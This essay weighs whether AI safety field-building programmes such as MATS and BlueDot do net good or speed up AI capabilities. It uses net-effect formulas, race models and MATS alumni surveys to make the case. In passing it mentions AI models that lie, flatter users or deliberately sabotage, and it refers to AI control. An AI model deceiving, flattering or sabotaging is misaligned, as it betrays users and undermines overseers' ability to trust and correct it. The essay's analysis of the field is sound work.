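# Does AI Safety Field-Building Do More Good Than Harm? Training Programmes, Talent Pipelines and Capabilities Spillover

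## AI safety field-building and the fear that it speeds up AI

AI safety field-building is work that increases the number or ability of people working on AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI from causing a catastrophe. Field-builders run student groups and courses, organise conferences, match beginners with mentors, advise people on their careers and give out grants. Some funders call this capacity-building. In 2017 a few dozen people worked full-time on reducing the risks of advanced AI. By 2025 more than a thousand did, according to *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. The guide attributes much of the growth to deliberate recruiting and training.

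Critics of field-building, many of whom work in AI safety themselves, fear that it also speeds up AI development. Frontier labs (companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind that train the most capable AI models) want to hire much the same people and can pay them far more. A programme meant to make AI safer could end up supplying these labs with staff, ideas and excitement, and so bring dangerous systems closer.

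### Safety work and capabilities work

Safety work is technical, policy or organisational work meant to reduce catastrophic risk from AI, such as testing whether a model will deceive its users or drafting a law on how companies must report accidents. Capabilities work is work whose main effect is to make AI systems more powerful or more useful, for instance by finding a training method that gets better results from the same computing power. A single project can be both, because safety work is defined by its intent and capabilities work by its effect.

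The skills used in safety and capabilities work overlap even more than the definitions do. A modern AI model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers that a computer adjusts during training. An engineer who wants a model to write better software chooses training examples, runs the training, measures the result, looks for the cause of any failures and tries again. A researcher who wants to know whether a model will lie under pressure goes through nearly the same steps. Both write the same kind of code, run it on the same chips and read many of the same papers, so someone who has learned to do either job well already has most of the skills needed for the other.

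The two groups also mix socially. The Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022) compared this to an imaginary "fossil fuel community" in which Exxon and Greenpeace go to the same parties and Greta Thunberg might get bored of protest and become a coal baron.

### From student group to job

Field-builders use the term "talent pipeline" for the path people take into the field, from outreach to a course, a fellowship and then a job. The example here follows Hanna, a fictional second-year mathematics student, through real programmes.

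A student might join the weekly reading group of a club such as Harvard's AI Safety Student Team because a friend goes. The company matters more to her than the readings. At a weekend retreat she meets people who work in AI safety, and she begins to see it as a possible career. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (Bergal, 2026) collects similar stories. Adam Kaufman, for example, joined the Harvard group's reading sessions, talked to the head of Redwood Research at a retreat, and went on to a fellowship and then a job there.

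Hanna next takes an online course from BlueDot Impact, the best-known provider of introductions to the subject. Its organisers are open about recruiting. According to *2022 AI Alignment Course* (2024), an early edition aimed to teach people about alignment (getting AI systems to do what their makers intend), motivate them to work in the field and help them do so.

At the bootcamp stage, Hanna moves from learning arguments to learning the practical engineering that technical safety research requires. ARENA, which runs at the LISA co-working space in London, teaches these skills. A graduate quoted in the Longterm Wiki thought it was the most useful thing that could happen to a mathematician who wants to enter the field. The training also makes Hanna noticeably more employable at a frontier lab, regardless of her opinion of such labs.

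The next step is a research fellowship. MATS, which began as a part-time project run by Stanford students, pairs each fellow with an experienced researcher for a 12-week project, mostly in Berkeley or London. For the cohort that starts in January 2027, it offers $6,400 a month, housing, meals and up to $16,000 a month of computing for technical projects. Fellows can apply to stay for another six to twelve months, and more than 80% of those who apply succeed. If Hanna had leaned towards policy, she might have gone instead to the fellowship at GovAI, a research centre for AI governance. Catherine Brewer, another of Bergal's examples, went from the Oxford effective altruism group to two fellowships, the second at GovAI, and then to a job at a large funder of AI safety.

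When the programme ends, Hanna looks for a job. She might join a non-profit such as Redwood, a government body such as the UK's AI Security Institute, or the safety team of a frontier lab. Her mentor may well work at such a lab, since MATS draws mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. A team trying to make the same lab's next model more capable would also have little reason to reject her CV.

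Few people pass through every stage in this order, and Bergal admits picking the stories. Most applicants never get as far as Hanna does. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of about three years of writing on the field's hiring needs, reports that many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants.

### How large the pipeline is

AI safety programmes train many people despite low acceptance rates. 80,000 Hours reports that Kairos and Constellation, two field-building organisations, expect programmes to train about 2,000 research fellows and around 300 other fellows in 2026. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* estimates that technical fellowships will produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026 alone. It also counts 15 to 20 governance and policy fellowships, and guesses that their graduates number in the mid-hundreds each year.

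The field had somewhat more than a thousand full-time staff in 2025, and the following year's fellows outnumber them, perhaps two to one. This comparison exaggerates the gap a little because some people do two or three fellowships and some already have a job in the field, but no plausible correction would make the two numbers equal.

MATS shows how quickly field-building programmes can grow. Around the start of 2026 it reported a total of 446 fellows over four years, and by August it reported 631 alumni. By its own count, three quarters of those who graduated before 2026 work in AI safety or security. During 2026 it moved to three fellowships a year and added a track for people who want to found organisations or become field-builders themselves.

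Much of the money for field-building comes from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of AI safety work. Its capacity-building team gave away more than $150 million in 2025. Bergal, who works on that team, says it has eleven staff, a third of the foundation's grantmakers on AI. The team's remit includes other global catastrophes, but it now deals mostly with AI. Its grantees include MATS, BlueDot, 80,000 Hours, Constellation and many university groups.

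### The multiplier argument

Bergal gives a simple version of the reason for spending so much on recruitment. Suppose you can either spend a little time on safety research or use that time to persuade an equally talented friend to do it for the rest of their career. If the friend agrees, you lose a little of your own output and gain almost all of theirs, which nearly doubles what you achieve in a lifetime.

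Bergal notes that this depends on how good your own research would have been and on how easily people of your ability can be recruited. A 2023 survey by the foundation provides some evidence on the second point. Of 329 respondents who worked in the field or were likely to, 60% named a programme or organisation the foundation funded among the four main influences on their careers. The true share could well be lower, because the foundation found some respondents through those programmes and respondents knew it was running the survey.

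80,000 Hours works the argument through for BlueDot. More than 7,000 people have taken part in its activities, and nearly 1,000 of them now have full-time jobs in AI safety. Suppose BlueDot made each of those 1,000 only 10% more likely to enter the field:

1,000 people × 0.10 = 100 additional careers

BlueDot has seven staff, so this comes to about fourteen careers per staff member, and hardly anyone could match that by doing research alone. But the 10% is an unmeasured assumption, chosen to look modest. The calculation also counts every career as an equal gain. If some of the people whose careers BlueDot changed do harm, those careers should be subtracted, and the leverage that makes field-building attractive would multiply that harm too.

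### How the worry arose

University clubs, retreats and workshops on AI risk multiplied in 2022 and 2023, and drew objections. Ryan Kidd, the director of MATS, recalls in *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025) that an influential 2022 memo opposed "mass movement building" in AI safety because it would dilute the field's quality. He lists the memo among the things that made rapid growth seem risky to funders. The claim that field-building helps AI labs is a separate objection, though people often raise the two together.

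That charge was one reason Lightcone decided in January 2023 to close the Berkeley office it had opened in August 2021 for people working on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival. The internal messages that Habryka and Pace published as *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (2023) gave several reasons, including the suspicion that much alignment research was hard to distinguish from capabilities research. Another was that people worried about AI had themselves brought about a good deal of AI progress, so an office that gathered them might be making things worse. By March at least one would-be organiser, in *Please help me sense-check my assumptions*, hoped critics would specify which kinds of movement building they opposed and why.

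In May 2023 Kidd (2023), in *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns*, set out three criticisms that programmes like MATS were facing:

- They produce more aspiring researchers than there are jobs or training places.
- They add to AI hype and progress by encouraging talented people who end up doing capabilities work.
- They weaken the field's reasoning by bringing in too many people who are naive or who defer too readily to others.

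Kidd called these concerns real and important, and answered each with features of the programme's design. Of the three, the shortage of safety jobs wastes training and disappoints applicants, but it may also add to capabilities work. People with new machine-learning skills who can't find a safety job usually find other work, and the labs are hiring. By Kidd's later figures, applications to MATS were growing 1.8-fold a year, while the number of researchers working in the field grew only 1.25-fold. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* attributes this gap partly to a scarcity of experienced researchers who could supervise beginners, which leads organisations to hire only those juniors who need little supervision.

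### Four routes to harm

Critics and defenders disagree about a programme's net sign, meaning whether on balance it leaves the risk from AI lower (positive) or higher (negative) than it would otherwise have been. 80,000 Hours and Bergal both accept that field-building can backfire, but judge that the good has clearly outweighed the harm. They know the programmes well, but Bergal funds field-building at a foundation that also pays for 80,000 Hours' work in the field, so their judgements are not independent.

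A safety programme can do harm through people, research, publicity or lower quality. The first three can lead to capabilities spillover, which is any capabilities progress that the programme causes. Lower quality harms the safety field itself.

The most direct way field-building could speed up AI is through people who enter a programme, gain skills, contacts or an interest in AI, and then go to work on making it more powerful. In the discussion under Kidd's essay, a former recruiter described helping at workshops for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organisations, between 2018 and 2020. The participant this recruiter most clearly influenced arrived with little interest in AI safety and left resolved to work on it. A few months later, that person left a job outside machine learning to do capabilities work at OpenAI. The recruiter called this "paradoxical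 impact", but still guessed that the workshops had done more good than harm. This is one case, and how much it matters depends partly on whether OpenAI would have got the same work from somebody else.

Safety research can speed up AI even if no safety researcher moves to capabilities work. If a researcher finds a way to make models follow instructions more reliably or invent fewer facts, a lab can use it in a product that sells better and pays for the next, stronger model. *What just happened?* (2026) makes the broadest version of this charge, that alignment researchers played a major part in advancing AI over the past decade, to the point where the distinction between alignment and capabilities research lost most of its meaning. Others think the benefits of much of this work outweigh the harm. One participant in the discussion of Kidd's essay argued that today's models lie and blunder so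 often that deliberate sabotage would be hard to pick out. On that view, training a model to behave better makes the dangerous cases easier to catch, even if it also makes the model more useful.

Publicity about AI risk can do harm because warning people how powerful AI may become can also make them want to build it. 80,000 Hours reports the view that the field has sped up AI by drawing attention to AI's economic potential. The same guide also reports the complaint that the field has become associated with liberal politics, making political agreement harder. That would raise the risk from AI without advancing capabilities. Bergal adds that outreach can misrepresent the main ideas to a wide audience or put off people who would have been sympathetic.

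The 2022 memo's concern is lower quality, usually called dilution, which is a fall in the average skill, judgement or independence of a field as it grows. *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach* traces part of the problem to the recruiters. Many of them are not experts in machine learning or AI safety, and wanting people to join gives them a reason to worry less about whether their arguments are sound. A student persuaded by a weak argument may go on to lead the next year's reading group.

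## How to work out whether a programme does net good

Of the four routes to harm, the one through people is the easiest to quantify, because programmes can find out where their alumni work. The net effect is the good done by the safety workers a programme adds, minus the harm done by the capabilities workers it adds. Raw headcounts need correcting because they include people who would have done the same kind of work without the programme.

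One correction is for additionality, the difference between what a person does after a programme and what they would have done without it. If Hanna, the fictional mathematics student, would have found a safety job without a fellowship, the fellowship added nothing by placing her in one. The other correction is for replaceability, the degree to which an employer would have got the same work from someone else. If Hanna joins the capabilities team of a lab that would otherwise have hired an equally good engineer a week later, she has given the lab about one extra week of an engineer's work.

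With both corrections, the calculation is:

Net effect = S × a × V − C × b × (1 − r) × H

- S is the number of alumni who do safety work.
- a is the share of those S people who would not have done it without the programme.
- V is the good that one typical safety worker does.
- C is the number of alumni who do capabilities work.
- b is the share of those C people who would not have done it without the programme.
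- r is the share of their work that their employers would have got from someone else.
- H is the harm that one typical capabilities worker does.

V and H must be in the same unit, for instance the change in the probability of a catastrophe. Nobody can measure either of them, but once the headcounts are fixed, the sign of the answer depends only on their ratio. That ratio, V ÷ H, is the exchange rate, E: the number of typical capabilities researchers whose harm equals the good done by one typical safety researcher. The programme does net good when

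S × a × E > C × b × (1 − r)

The formula simplifies by leaving out a replaceability term for safety jobs, although other people could often do those too. *When is AI safety research harmful* makes this point about practical work on current models, which AI companies have commercial reasons to do themselves. If an outsider does it for them, they can spend the money they save on capabilities.

The formula also underestimates the effect of people switching between capabilities and safety work. Kidd argued in 2023 that most MATS fellows would have gone into AI or machine learning anyway, since the median fellow was already a graduate student in a technical subject. Suppose one of them would have taken a capabilities job, but MATS led her to work on safety instead. The world gains a safety worker and loses some capabilities work, so her switch is worth V + (1 − r) × H rather than V alone. A switch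 from safety to capabilities does the same amount of harm.

### What one safety researcher is worth

People at MATS have made two estimates of the exchange rate between safety and capabilities researchers. In 2023 Kidd judged that one additional median MATS fellow working on safety would offset 5 to 10 additional median capabilities researchers. He reasoned that most capabilities researchers do work with little bearing on dangerous AI, such as image generation, and that safety research still had more easy gains left. Even if a cohort produced one to five capabilities researchers, which he thought very unlikely, he expected the rest of the cohort to outweigh them.

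The higher estimate comes from a commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* who refers to MATS graduates as "our alumni". The commenter now puts the break-even point nearer 100 capabilities researchers per safety researcher, but calls 10 a reasonable view. The commenter also reports, from the programme's own career data, that MATS alumni in safety jobs outnumber those in capabilities jobs 8 to 1.

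With that 8:1 ratio and no other correction (a = b = 1 and r = 0), there are eight safety hires for every capabilities hire, and the net effect is 8V − H. This is negative only if one capabilities hire does more than eight times as much harm as one safety hire does good. The exchange rate E would then have to be below 1/8, and Kidd's lower figure of 5 is 40 times as high.

Both estimates are guesses by people with a stake in the answer, and both describe the median researcher. Multiplying the median by a headcount can give the wrong total if a few people do most of the good or most of the harm, because the total depends on the average, which can be far from the median. A participant in the same discussion thought most current alignment work was useless, like most work in any field. On that view, the median safety researcher achieves nothing, even if the average achievement per researcher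 is substantial.

The capabilities side has a similar problem. An alumnus who joins the team training a frontier lab's next model may do much more harm than one of Kidd's image-generation researchers. If a tenth of capabilities researchers did nearly all the harm, someone who joined that tenth would do about ten times the average harm, and an exchange rate of 10 would fall to 1, which is still well above 1/8.

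### One hundred alumni

Suppose a programme has 100 alumni, of whom 80 do safety work, 10 do capabilities work and 10 do something else. Suppose too that one in five people in each group would not be doing that work without the programme, and that labs would have got half of the added capabilities work from someone else. The programme then added 80 × 0.2 = 16 safety workers and 10 × 0.2 = 2 capabilities workers, but only one worker's worth of extra capabilities work. If V is the value of one safety worker's work and H is the harm from one capabilities worker's work, the net effect is 16V − H.

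The table sets this case beside some others. All the percentages are invented.

| a | b | r | Added safety workers | Added capabilities workers, net of replacement | Net effect is negative if |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 80 | 10 | H is above 8V |
| 20% | 20% | 50% | 16 | 1 | H is above 16V |
| 10% | 50% | 20% | 8 | 4 | H is above 2V |
| 5% | 80% | 0% | 4 | 8 | H is above 0.5V |

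When additionality is the same on both sides, it cancels out of the threshold, so only replaceability changes the result. The last two rows describe a programme where most of the safety alumni would have gone into safety anyway, but most of the capabilities alumni would not otherwise have gone into capabilities. That could happen if committed people fill most of the places and the programme teaches a few newcomers skills they later use at a lab. Kidd's view that most fellows were bound for AI regardless suggests that b is low instead.

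Even the last row is positive at Kidd's lower exchange rate, since 4 × 5 = 20 is more than 8. The corrections affect the size of the benefit more than its sign, reducing it from 80 safety workers to 16 or 4. That reduction would matter to a funder comparing field-building with paying for research directly, even if the net effect stayed positive.

These figures leave out the capabilities progress that safety workers cause through their own research. Suppose each safety worker causes a quarter as much progress as a typical capabilities worker. The 16 safety workers in the second row would then cause as much as 4 capabilities workers, while the alumni who went into capabilities jobs would cause as much as 1. No career survey would show the progress caused by safety research.

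*Dual-Useness is a Ratio* recommends judging a safety technique by how much it helps safety relative to capabilities, instead of classifying it as safe or dangerous. It predicts that researchers who have many ideas and drop them easily will do better on this measure than those attached to one big idea, because they can choose which ideas to pursue.

### Is a better ratio enough?

Another commenter under *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* offered a defence that seems to need no exchange rate. If there were 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and MATS sent 500 people to each side, capabilities would grow by 5% to 10,500 and safety by 50% to 1,500. The ratio would improve from 10:1 to 7:1. The commenter made the numbers up and thought an even split very pessimistic, so a real programme should do better.

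This works if the two sides are in a race and each moves at a speed proportional to its staff. Suppose capabilities researchers need 50,000 researcher-years to build a dangerous AI, and safety researchers need 6,000 to learn how to control it. Before the addition, capabilities researchers finish in 5 years and safety researchers in 6, which is too late. Afterwards, capabilities researchers finish in 4.76 years and safety researchers in 4. The programme has brought the dangerous AI forward by about three months, but safety researchers now learn how to control it before it is built.

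Whether an improved ratio of safety to capabilities research is good enough depends on how much work each side has left. *FAI Research Constraints and AGI Side Effects* (Gooen and Shovelain, 2015) shows this for single research projects. ("FAI" is friendly AI, and "AGI" is artificial general intelligence, a system that can do any intellectual task a human can.) A project passes its test if the project's ratio of safety to capabilities research is higher than the ratio for the work still to be done. If safety needs 2,000 more units and capabilities 200, a project must yield more than 10 units of safety for each unit of capabilities. In the paper's example, a mathematics paper with a ratio of 11 passes, but a rat simulation fails even though it contributes six times as much to safety as to capabilities.

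If each person produces the same amount of research, the programme with 500 recruits in safety and 500 in capabilities has a ratio of 1. It passes easily if safety needs 6,000 researcher-years and capabilities needs 50,000. If safety instead needs ten times as much work as capabilities, the ratio must be above 10, so this programme fails badly and one with an uncorrected ratio of 8:1 also fails. But if labs would have found other people to do half of the capabilities work anyway, the 8:1 ratio becomes 16:1, which passes.

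A programme can improve the balance of staff between safety and capabilities and still fail. If safety has ten times as much work to do as capabilities and a tenth of the people, it is on course to lose with or without the programme. It can win only if research later shifts heavily towards safety, and capabilities progress made today leaves less time for that shift to help.

### When more people can't speed up the work

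A commenter on Gooen and Shovelain's essay pointed out that their model leaves out work that must happen in sequence, where some results depend on earlier ones and extra staff can't shorten the wait. Gooen and Shovelain replied that they had kept the model simple on purpose. The omission matters a great deal for the ratio argument, as a small change to the race shows.

Capabilities work still needs 50,000 researcher-years. Safety work now needs only 4,500, but it takes at least 4.8 calendar years however many people do it.

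| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities researchers | 10,000 | 10,500 |
| Safety researchers | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Capabilities finishes in | 5.0 years | 4.76 years |
| Safety would finish in, on staff alone | 4.5 years | 3.0 years |
| Safety actually finishes in | 4.8 years | 4.8 years |

Before the addition, safety work finishes about ten weeks ahead of capabilities work. Afterwards, it finishes two weeks behind, even though the ratio of capabilities to safety researchers improves from 10:1 to 7:1, exactly as before. The 500 extra safety researchers make no difference because a lack of staff was not what held safety work back. Capabilities work, however, finishes three months sooner with its 500 extra researchers.

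The example disproves the claim that a better ratio must help, but it works only for a narrow range of values. With these staff numbers, the programme turns a win into a loss only if the minimum time for safety is between 4.76 and 5 years. It turns a loss into a win over a wider range, whenever safety needs between 5,000 and about 7,100 researcher-years and its minimum time is under 4.76 years. At MATS's 8:1 ratio, 500 safety recruits would come with about 62 capabilities recruits, and the range of minimum times for which the programme does harm would shrink from three months to about eleven days.

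But somebody who is sure that safety progress is limited by calendar time rather than staff will find no ratio of safety to capabilities researchers acceptable, because on that view extra safety staff add nothing and even one extra capabilities researcher leaves slightly less time.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute came close to this position in *A note about differential technological development*, his reply to researchers who admit that their work advances capabilities but say it advances alignment more. In his simplified model, alignment takes 1,000 person-years of work. Many people can do 900 of them in parallel, in five-year pieces. The other 100 consist of four pieces that take 25 years each, however many people are available. If AGI is 26 years away, research that brings it two years closer is fatal, even if it completes all 900 of the parallel years, because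 24 years is too short to finish the 25-year pieces.

Soares thinks such long pieces of work exist because alignment still lacks the right concepts. He compares developing them to developing general relativity, which he doubts anyone could have done without years of mostly solitary thought. He also argues that fields tend to build on subtly wrong ideas until a new generation, trained on those ideas, sees past them, and that alignment may need several such rounds. He accepts that observing how present models behave is easy to divide among researchers, but he objects to spending scarce time on the kind of research that was never going to delay progress.

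Kidd had some of the same worries but recommended nearly the opposite. In the discussion memo *Parallelizing AI alignment research*, Kidd (2023) argued that the field should run more lines of research at once. Kidd reasoned that if time is short, the existing teams may not finish, so it makes sense to back several plans that would fail for different reasons.

More people can help with slow work even if they can't speed it up, because more teams can attempt it. Suppose each team has a 10% chance of solving the problem in time. If their chances are independent, ten teams have a 65% chance that at least one succeeds. If faster capabilities progress halves each team's chance to 5%, ten teams have a 40% chance, and it takes twenty to get back to about 65%. Adding teams helps less if they share a mistaken assumption, because they would fail together.

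Kidd's memo is also relevant to V. It says the main shortage is of research leads, people who can choose a problem and direct others, and that engineers and assistants are much easier to train or hire. It gives the example of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which, after a long hiring freeze, hired five people as soon as a new lead arrived. An alumnus who goes on to lead a team could therefore be worth as much as several who join one.

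The dispute came up again when Kidd tried to estimate how large the field should be. He supposed that aligning a transformative AI would take as much work as the Apollo programme, which employed 90,000 engineers and scientists for nine years. He allowed three years for the work and assumed AI assistance would make each researcher 30 times as productive. That gives 810,000 person-years ÷ (3 years × 30) = 9,000 researchers, several times the size of the field in 2025.

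Garrett Baker replied that a calculation like this will always make more growth look better unless it accounts for work that must be done in sequence, which adding people can't speed up. If that work is the constraint, it would be better to grow more slowly and recruit people who are good at it. Buck Shlegeris, the head of Redwood Research, thought it a stretch to combine the numbers at all, and suspected that two of the forecasts behind them contradicted each other.

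AI systems that do research could also shorten the sequence itself, by doing in months the thinking that takes people decades. *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* accepts that more capable models will probably become good at conceptual alignment research. It expects trust to be the bottleneck, because developers still can't reliably stop models from flattering their users, let alone from doing something worse. The minimum time for safety would then depend on how fast people can check the AI systems' work.

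### Safety work that brings deployment forward

So far V has been positive or zero. Wei Dai, a long-standing writer on AI risk, thinks it may be negative for much safety work. In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, Dai (2025) calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can see and understand it, and so are unlikely to release an AI until someone solves it. An example is an AI that helps users build biological weapons. Illegible problems are obscure or easy to overlook, so leaders may release an AI without solving them. Solving the legible problems therefore removes the obstacle to release and leaves less time to solve the illegible ones.

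Whether safety research reduces risk can depend on what a company would have done without it. In an invented case, a company will release a powerful AI if it puts the risk of catastrophe below 5%. The risk is 20%, and safety researchers bring it down to 4%. If the company would otherwise have waited, the research exposes everyone to a 4% risk they would not have faced. If the company would have released the AI at 20% anyway, the research cuts the risk by 16 percentage points.

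*When is AI safety research harmful*, an earlier essay, adds that whether safety research does good or harm depends heavily on how AI fails. Its example is a household robot that nobody could sell because it sometimes kills babies. If danger grows gradually with capability, fixing the robot also makes later systems safer. But if AI looks safe up to some threshold and then abruptly becomes dangerous, the fix mainly creates a profitable industry that reaches that threshold sooner.

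To put this into the formula, let q be the share of added safety workers whose research mainly makes current systems fit for release, and let L be the harm each of them does by bringing release forward. Then:

Net effect = S × a × [(1 − q) × V − q × L] − C × b × (1 − r) × H

Some of the 16 added safety workers in the earlier example may do work that hastens releases. Assume each of them does half as much harm as one of the others does good. If a quarter of the 16 do such work, the safety side comes to 12V − 2V, or 10V, and the programme still looks good. If three quarters do, it comes to 4V − 6V, or −2V. The programme is then harmful even if none of its alumni goes into capabilities, so no exchange rate can make it do net good, and expanding it increases the harm.

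A commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* made a related criticism of "local" alignment, meaning methods that keep current systems aligned but will not work on far more capable ones. The commenter would count people who work on these methods as capabilities workers, and thought most of MATS was focused on the local problem, though not necessarily by mistake. The commenter no longer held the most extreme version of this view.

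Suppose 60 of the 80 safety alumni do work of this kind. Counting them as ordinary capabilities researchers changes the tally from 80 safety and 10 capabilities researchers to 20 and 70. With no other correction, the break-even exchange rate rises from 1/8 to 3.5, which is still below Kidd's 5. To show that the programme does net harm at his rate, critics would also have to argue that these 60 people do more harm than ordinary capabilities researchers, because they remove what was holding back release.

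That claim fails if nothing was holding release back. One reader of Dai's essay pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler". Dai answered a similar objection by saying that his argument could be limited to whichever problems do delay release. That is a fair reply, but limiting the argument this way lowers q, perhaps by a lot.

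Another reader distrusted any argument that people shouldn't make things better because others will respond badly. Dai answered that the usual argument against capabilities work has the same form, since a more capable AI also does harm only if someone releases it or fails to secure it.

Dai also records the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's counterargument that researchers may need to practise on obvious problems before they can solve some obscure ones. For example, training models on human ratings of their answers made chatbots easier to sell, but it may also have built skills that researchers will need to align much stronger systems. Work that hastens release could then be a necessary step towards work that does not, and its V would include part of the value of that later work. Dai questions how far the later work depends on the earlier work, and would ask Christiano whether any less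 legible problems would be safer to work on.

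## Where programme alumni end up

The formula for a programme's net effect starts with the number of alumni who do safety work and the number who do capabilities work. For research fellowships, most published figures put the safety share at roughly 80%. Estimates of the capabilities share range from 1.4% to about 10%, which would be about 8 to 60 people in a programme with 600 alumni.

### The 2024 survey of MATS alumni

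The lowest estimate comes from a survey that MATS ran in early and mid-2024 of alumni from its first four programmes, held from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. It received 72 replies, a response rate of 46%. Of those who replied, 49% had a job or internship in AI alignment or control ("control" means keeping an AI from doing damage even if its aims are bad). Another 29% did alignment research independently, and one person, or 1.4%, worked on capabilities.

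MATS's headline figure of 78% in alignment includes independent researchers as well as people with a job or internship. Independent researchers often live on short grants. One respondent found this too stressful to continue, and after years of applying for safety jobs had begun to doubt whether it was worth it. Someone in that position counts towards the 78% today but might be writing software for an AI company a year later. Without the independent researchers, the figure falls to 49%.

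About a fifth of respondents did neither alignment nor capabilities work. One was a postdoc who worked on an unrelated topic but still thought about alignment in their spare time.

MATS first published the capabilities figure as 7%, or five people, and then corrected it to one person. Two of the five had not finished the programme by the survey's cut-off date. Two more were eligible but first answered in September 2024, too late to be included in the statistics. MATS still described the jobs of all three eligible alumni. One was on Anthropic's pretraining team, and another did both alignment and pretraining work there. The third had ticked the capabilities box while working on start-ups meant to make AI safer, at an incubator run by Entrepreneur First.

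Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a language model, in which the model learns from an enormous body of text. Working on a pretraining team is one of the clearest cases of capabilities work. A lenient reader could therefore count only the person on the pretraining team as having worked on capabilities, while a stricter one would add the person who did both kinds of work.

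Respondents to the survey also classified their own jobs. In *All of Ryan Kidd's Comments + Replies*, Kidd says that people on the safety teams of large AI companies generally chose alignment or control, and some also chose capabilities. A critic who regards those teams as part of the companies' product development would classify many of these jobs differently.

Kidd also considered adding the two late respondents who worked on capabilities, which would raise the figure to 3 out of 74, or 4.1%. He rightly decided against it, because several other alumni had also answered late and adding only those two would exaggerate the capabilities share. But people who respond late may resemble those who never respond, so the share among late respondents matters too. Two capabilities workers would be 17% of a dozen late answers or 5% of forty, compared with 1.4% among alumni who answered on time. Kidd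 wrote that "several" others answered late, so the total was probably closer to a dozen.

### The alumni who did not answer

More than half of the alumni did not reply in time, and they may differ from those who did. Alumni who have left the field have less reason to fill in a form for an AI safety programme, and those who now train models for a living may prefer not to. The survey therefore probably overstates the share of alumni working in safety, but this is not certain because busy people in safety jobs ignore surveys too.

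The true share of alumni in capabilities work is a weighted average:

True share = 0.46 × share among respondents + 0.54 × share among non-respondents

Suppose the true share in 2024 was 10%. Then:

0.10 = 0.46 × 0.014 + 0.54 × x, so x ≈ 0.17

For 10% of all 157 alumni to be doing capabilities work, about 17% of the non-respondents would have had to be doing it. Ten percent of the alumni is 15 or 16 people. One of them is among the 72 respondents, which leaves 14 or 15 among the 85 who did not answer. That is twelve times the rate among respondents, which is a big gap but not an absurd one. For a true share of 5%, only about 8% of the non-respondents would have had to be doing capabilities work.

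If 10% of alumni had been working on capabilities, that would have been 15 or 16 people, and about seven of them would have answered the survey had they responded at the same rate as everyone else. MATS heard from one. Chance alone would poorly explain that gap, so either the true share was well below 10% at the time, or people doing capabilities work avoided the survey.

Non-response could distort the safety share just as much. If half of the non-respondents did alignment work, the true figure was 63% rather than 78%. It could be as low as 36% if none of them did, or as high as 90% if all of them did.

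Even if all 85 non-respondents were doing capabilities work, the programme would not come close to being harmful at the exchange rates that people at MATS have proposed. In that case, it would have 56 alumni in safety and 86 in capabilities. If we ignore what they would have done without the programme, it breaks even when one safety researcher offsets about 1.5 capabilities researchers. Kidd's lower estimate was 5. A critic who argues from this survey that MATS does net harm has to dispute the exchange rate, whether the programme led people into the safety jobs, or the value of the work that the 56 people do.

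### MATS's later figures

Surveys miss people, so MATS also began to look alumni up. In 2024 Kidd wrote that the programme was researching where each alumnus had ended up, since this information is usually public, and would share the results separately. In autumn 2025, when it advertised its ninth programme, MATS reported that 80% of the alumni who had graduated before 2025 were working on AI safety or security. A few months later it put the share at about 80% of alumni, without giving a cut-off date. The three-quarters figure it gave in August 2026 covered everyone who had graduated before 2026.

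The apparently steady trend from 78% in 2024 combines somewhat different measures. The 2024 survey asked about alignment and control, while the later figures include security, which can cover anything from protecting a model against theft to using AI to find flaws in software. If a programme's alumni had moved from alignment into security, the figures would show no change.

The cut-off date matters because MATS pays many fellows to stay on after the programme. In the programme before the autumn 2025 announcement, 75 of 98 fellows went on to six more months of funded research. They are working on safety, but MATS is paying them to, so a figure that includes recent graduates partly measures how many people the programme has kept. The autumn figure mostly avoids this problem because it counts only people who graduated before 2025, which makes it the more useful of the two 80% claims.

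In an earlier follow-up, MATS interviewed and surveyed the 36 people on its spring 2024 extension about five months after the programme, once the extension had ended. It found that 61% worked full-time on AI safety and another 22% did some safety-related work, for a total of 83% if both groups are counted. A third of the 36 were doing independent research.

The announcements give much less detail about frontier labs. MATS counted more than 200 alumni across organisations that include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, but also the UK's AI Security Institute, the think tank RAND and non-profits such as Redwood Research. The total therefore doesn't show how many alumni work at labs or on which teams.

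The only capabilities figure from this later tracking is the 8:1 ratio of safety to capabilities jobs. It implies that 10% of alumni work in capabilities if 80% work in safety, or about 9% if 75% do. The comment that reported the ratio gives no headcounts, date or definition, which is a serious weakness because so much of the argument depends on it. However, the ratio comes from career records rather than a voluntary survey, and the commenter, who seems to be affiliated with MATS, had little reason to overstate the share of alumni in capabilities.

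### The 2025 survey and its impossible column

MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 responses, 106 of which it later analysed by cohort. The programme had trained about 450 people by then, so the response rate was probably around 27%. Almost a third of the 106 responses came from the newest cohort or its extension.

The cohort table shows that between 83% and 100% of each cohort work at an AI safety organisation. Across all cohorts, that is 101 of 106 people, or 95%. MATS's commentary on the same data gives the share as "50–80%+". Both figures can be right only if they use different definitions. The commentary counts only AI safety non-profits and companies, which may be a narrower category than the table's.

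The table's column for frontier labs is even stranger. Its figures range from 50% to 100% and amount to 86 of the 106 respondents. At least 81 people would then have to work at both a safety organisation and a frontier lab. A researcher on Anthropic's safety team might reasonably count as both, but it is hard to believe that three quarters of all respondents do. The table also lists all 18 respondents from the extension of the summer 2025 programme as working at a frontier lab, although they would have only just begun that extension when they answered.

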